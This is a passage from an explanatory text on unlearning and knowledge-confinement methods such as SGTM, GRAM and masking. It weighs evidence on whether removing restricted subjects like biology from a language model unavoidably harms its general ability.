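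#### Separating entanglement from co-adaptation

Ablation can damage general ability either because the shared parameters had come to depend on the region or because the ability requires the removed knowledge. Brief retraining on general text helps to tell these apart. In the first case, the shared parameters can quickly learn to work without the region. In the second, they would have to relearn the removed knowledge.

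In the virology model, ablation at first greatly worsened performance on general text, but brief retraining restored nearly all of the lost performance, which suggests co-adaptation. Measurements taken immediately after ablation would have made it seem that confinement harmed useful learning far more than it did.

#### What the results say about the argument

Several results fit the claim that some loss is unavoidable. If removing one subject harms others because they overlap, the harm should be greatest in the closest subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology with SGTM, the model lost far more in medicine, chemistry and the environment than in more distant subjects.

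Training on restricted text can also help a model learn other subjects. When Roland and colleagues filtered out all text on the four restricted subjects, the compute ratio on general text was 0.92. It was 0.99 when half of the labels were missing, which left some restricted text in the training data. They think the difference probably comes from knowledge transfer between subjects. guydar expects narrow masks based on meaning to lose transfer in the same way.

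Evidence also supports the reply, though the support depends on the kind of mask. At the same loss on other subjects, SGTM removed more biology than either document filter, even when the comparison used only the neighbouring subjects. Cloud and colleagues had hoped for this better trade-off, although SGTM needed more computation to reach the same general ability. With half the labels missing, GRAM removed far more restricted ability than filtering and lost only a little general ability. Its compute ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

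With complete labels, GRAM only matched filtering, although it could replace several training runs with one. That saves computation but does not make the subjects less entangled. The strict masks on repeated stories made the trade-off worse because they prevented neurons from learning useful information they needed. Masks therefore improve the trade-off only when they let the shared parameters learn from enough of the data and train without the reserved region.

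NULLs provide the clearest example of a limit that no mask can overcome. When Ghosal and colleagues switched off an article's sinks, the facts that survived were ones a model could infer from other articles. To remove those facts too, a developer would have to remove some of what the model learned from the other articles, including facts it was supposed to keep.
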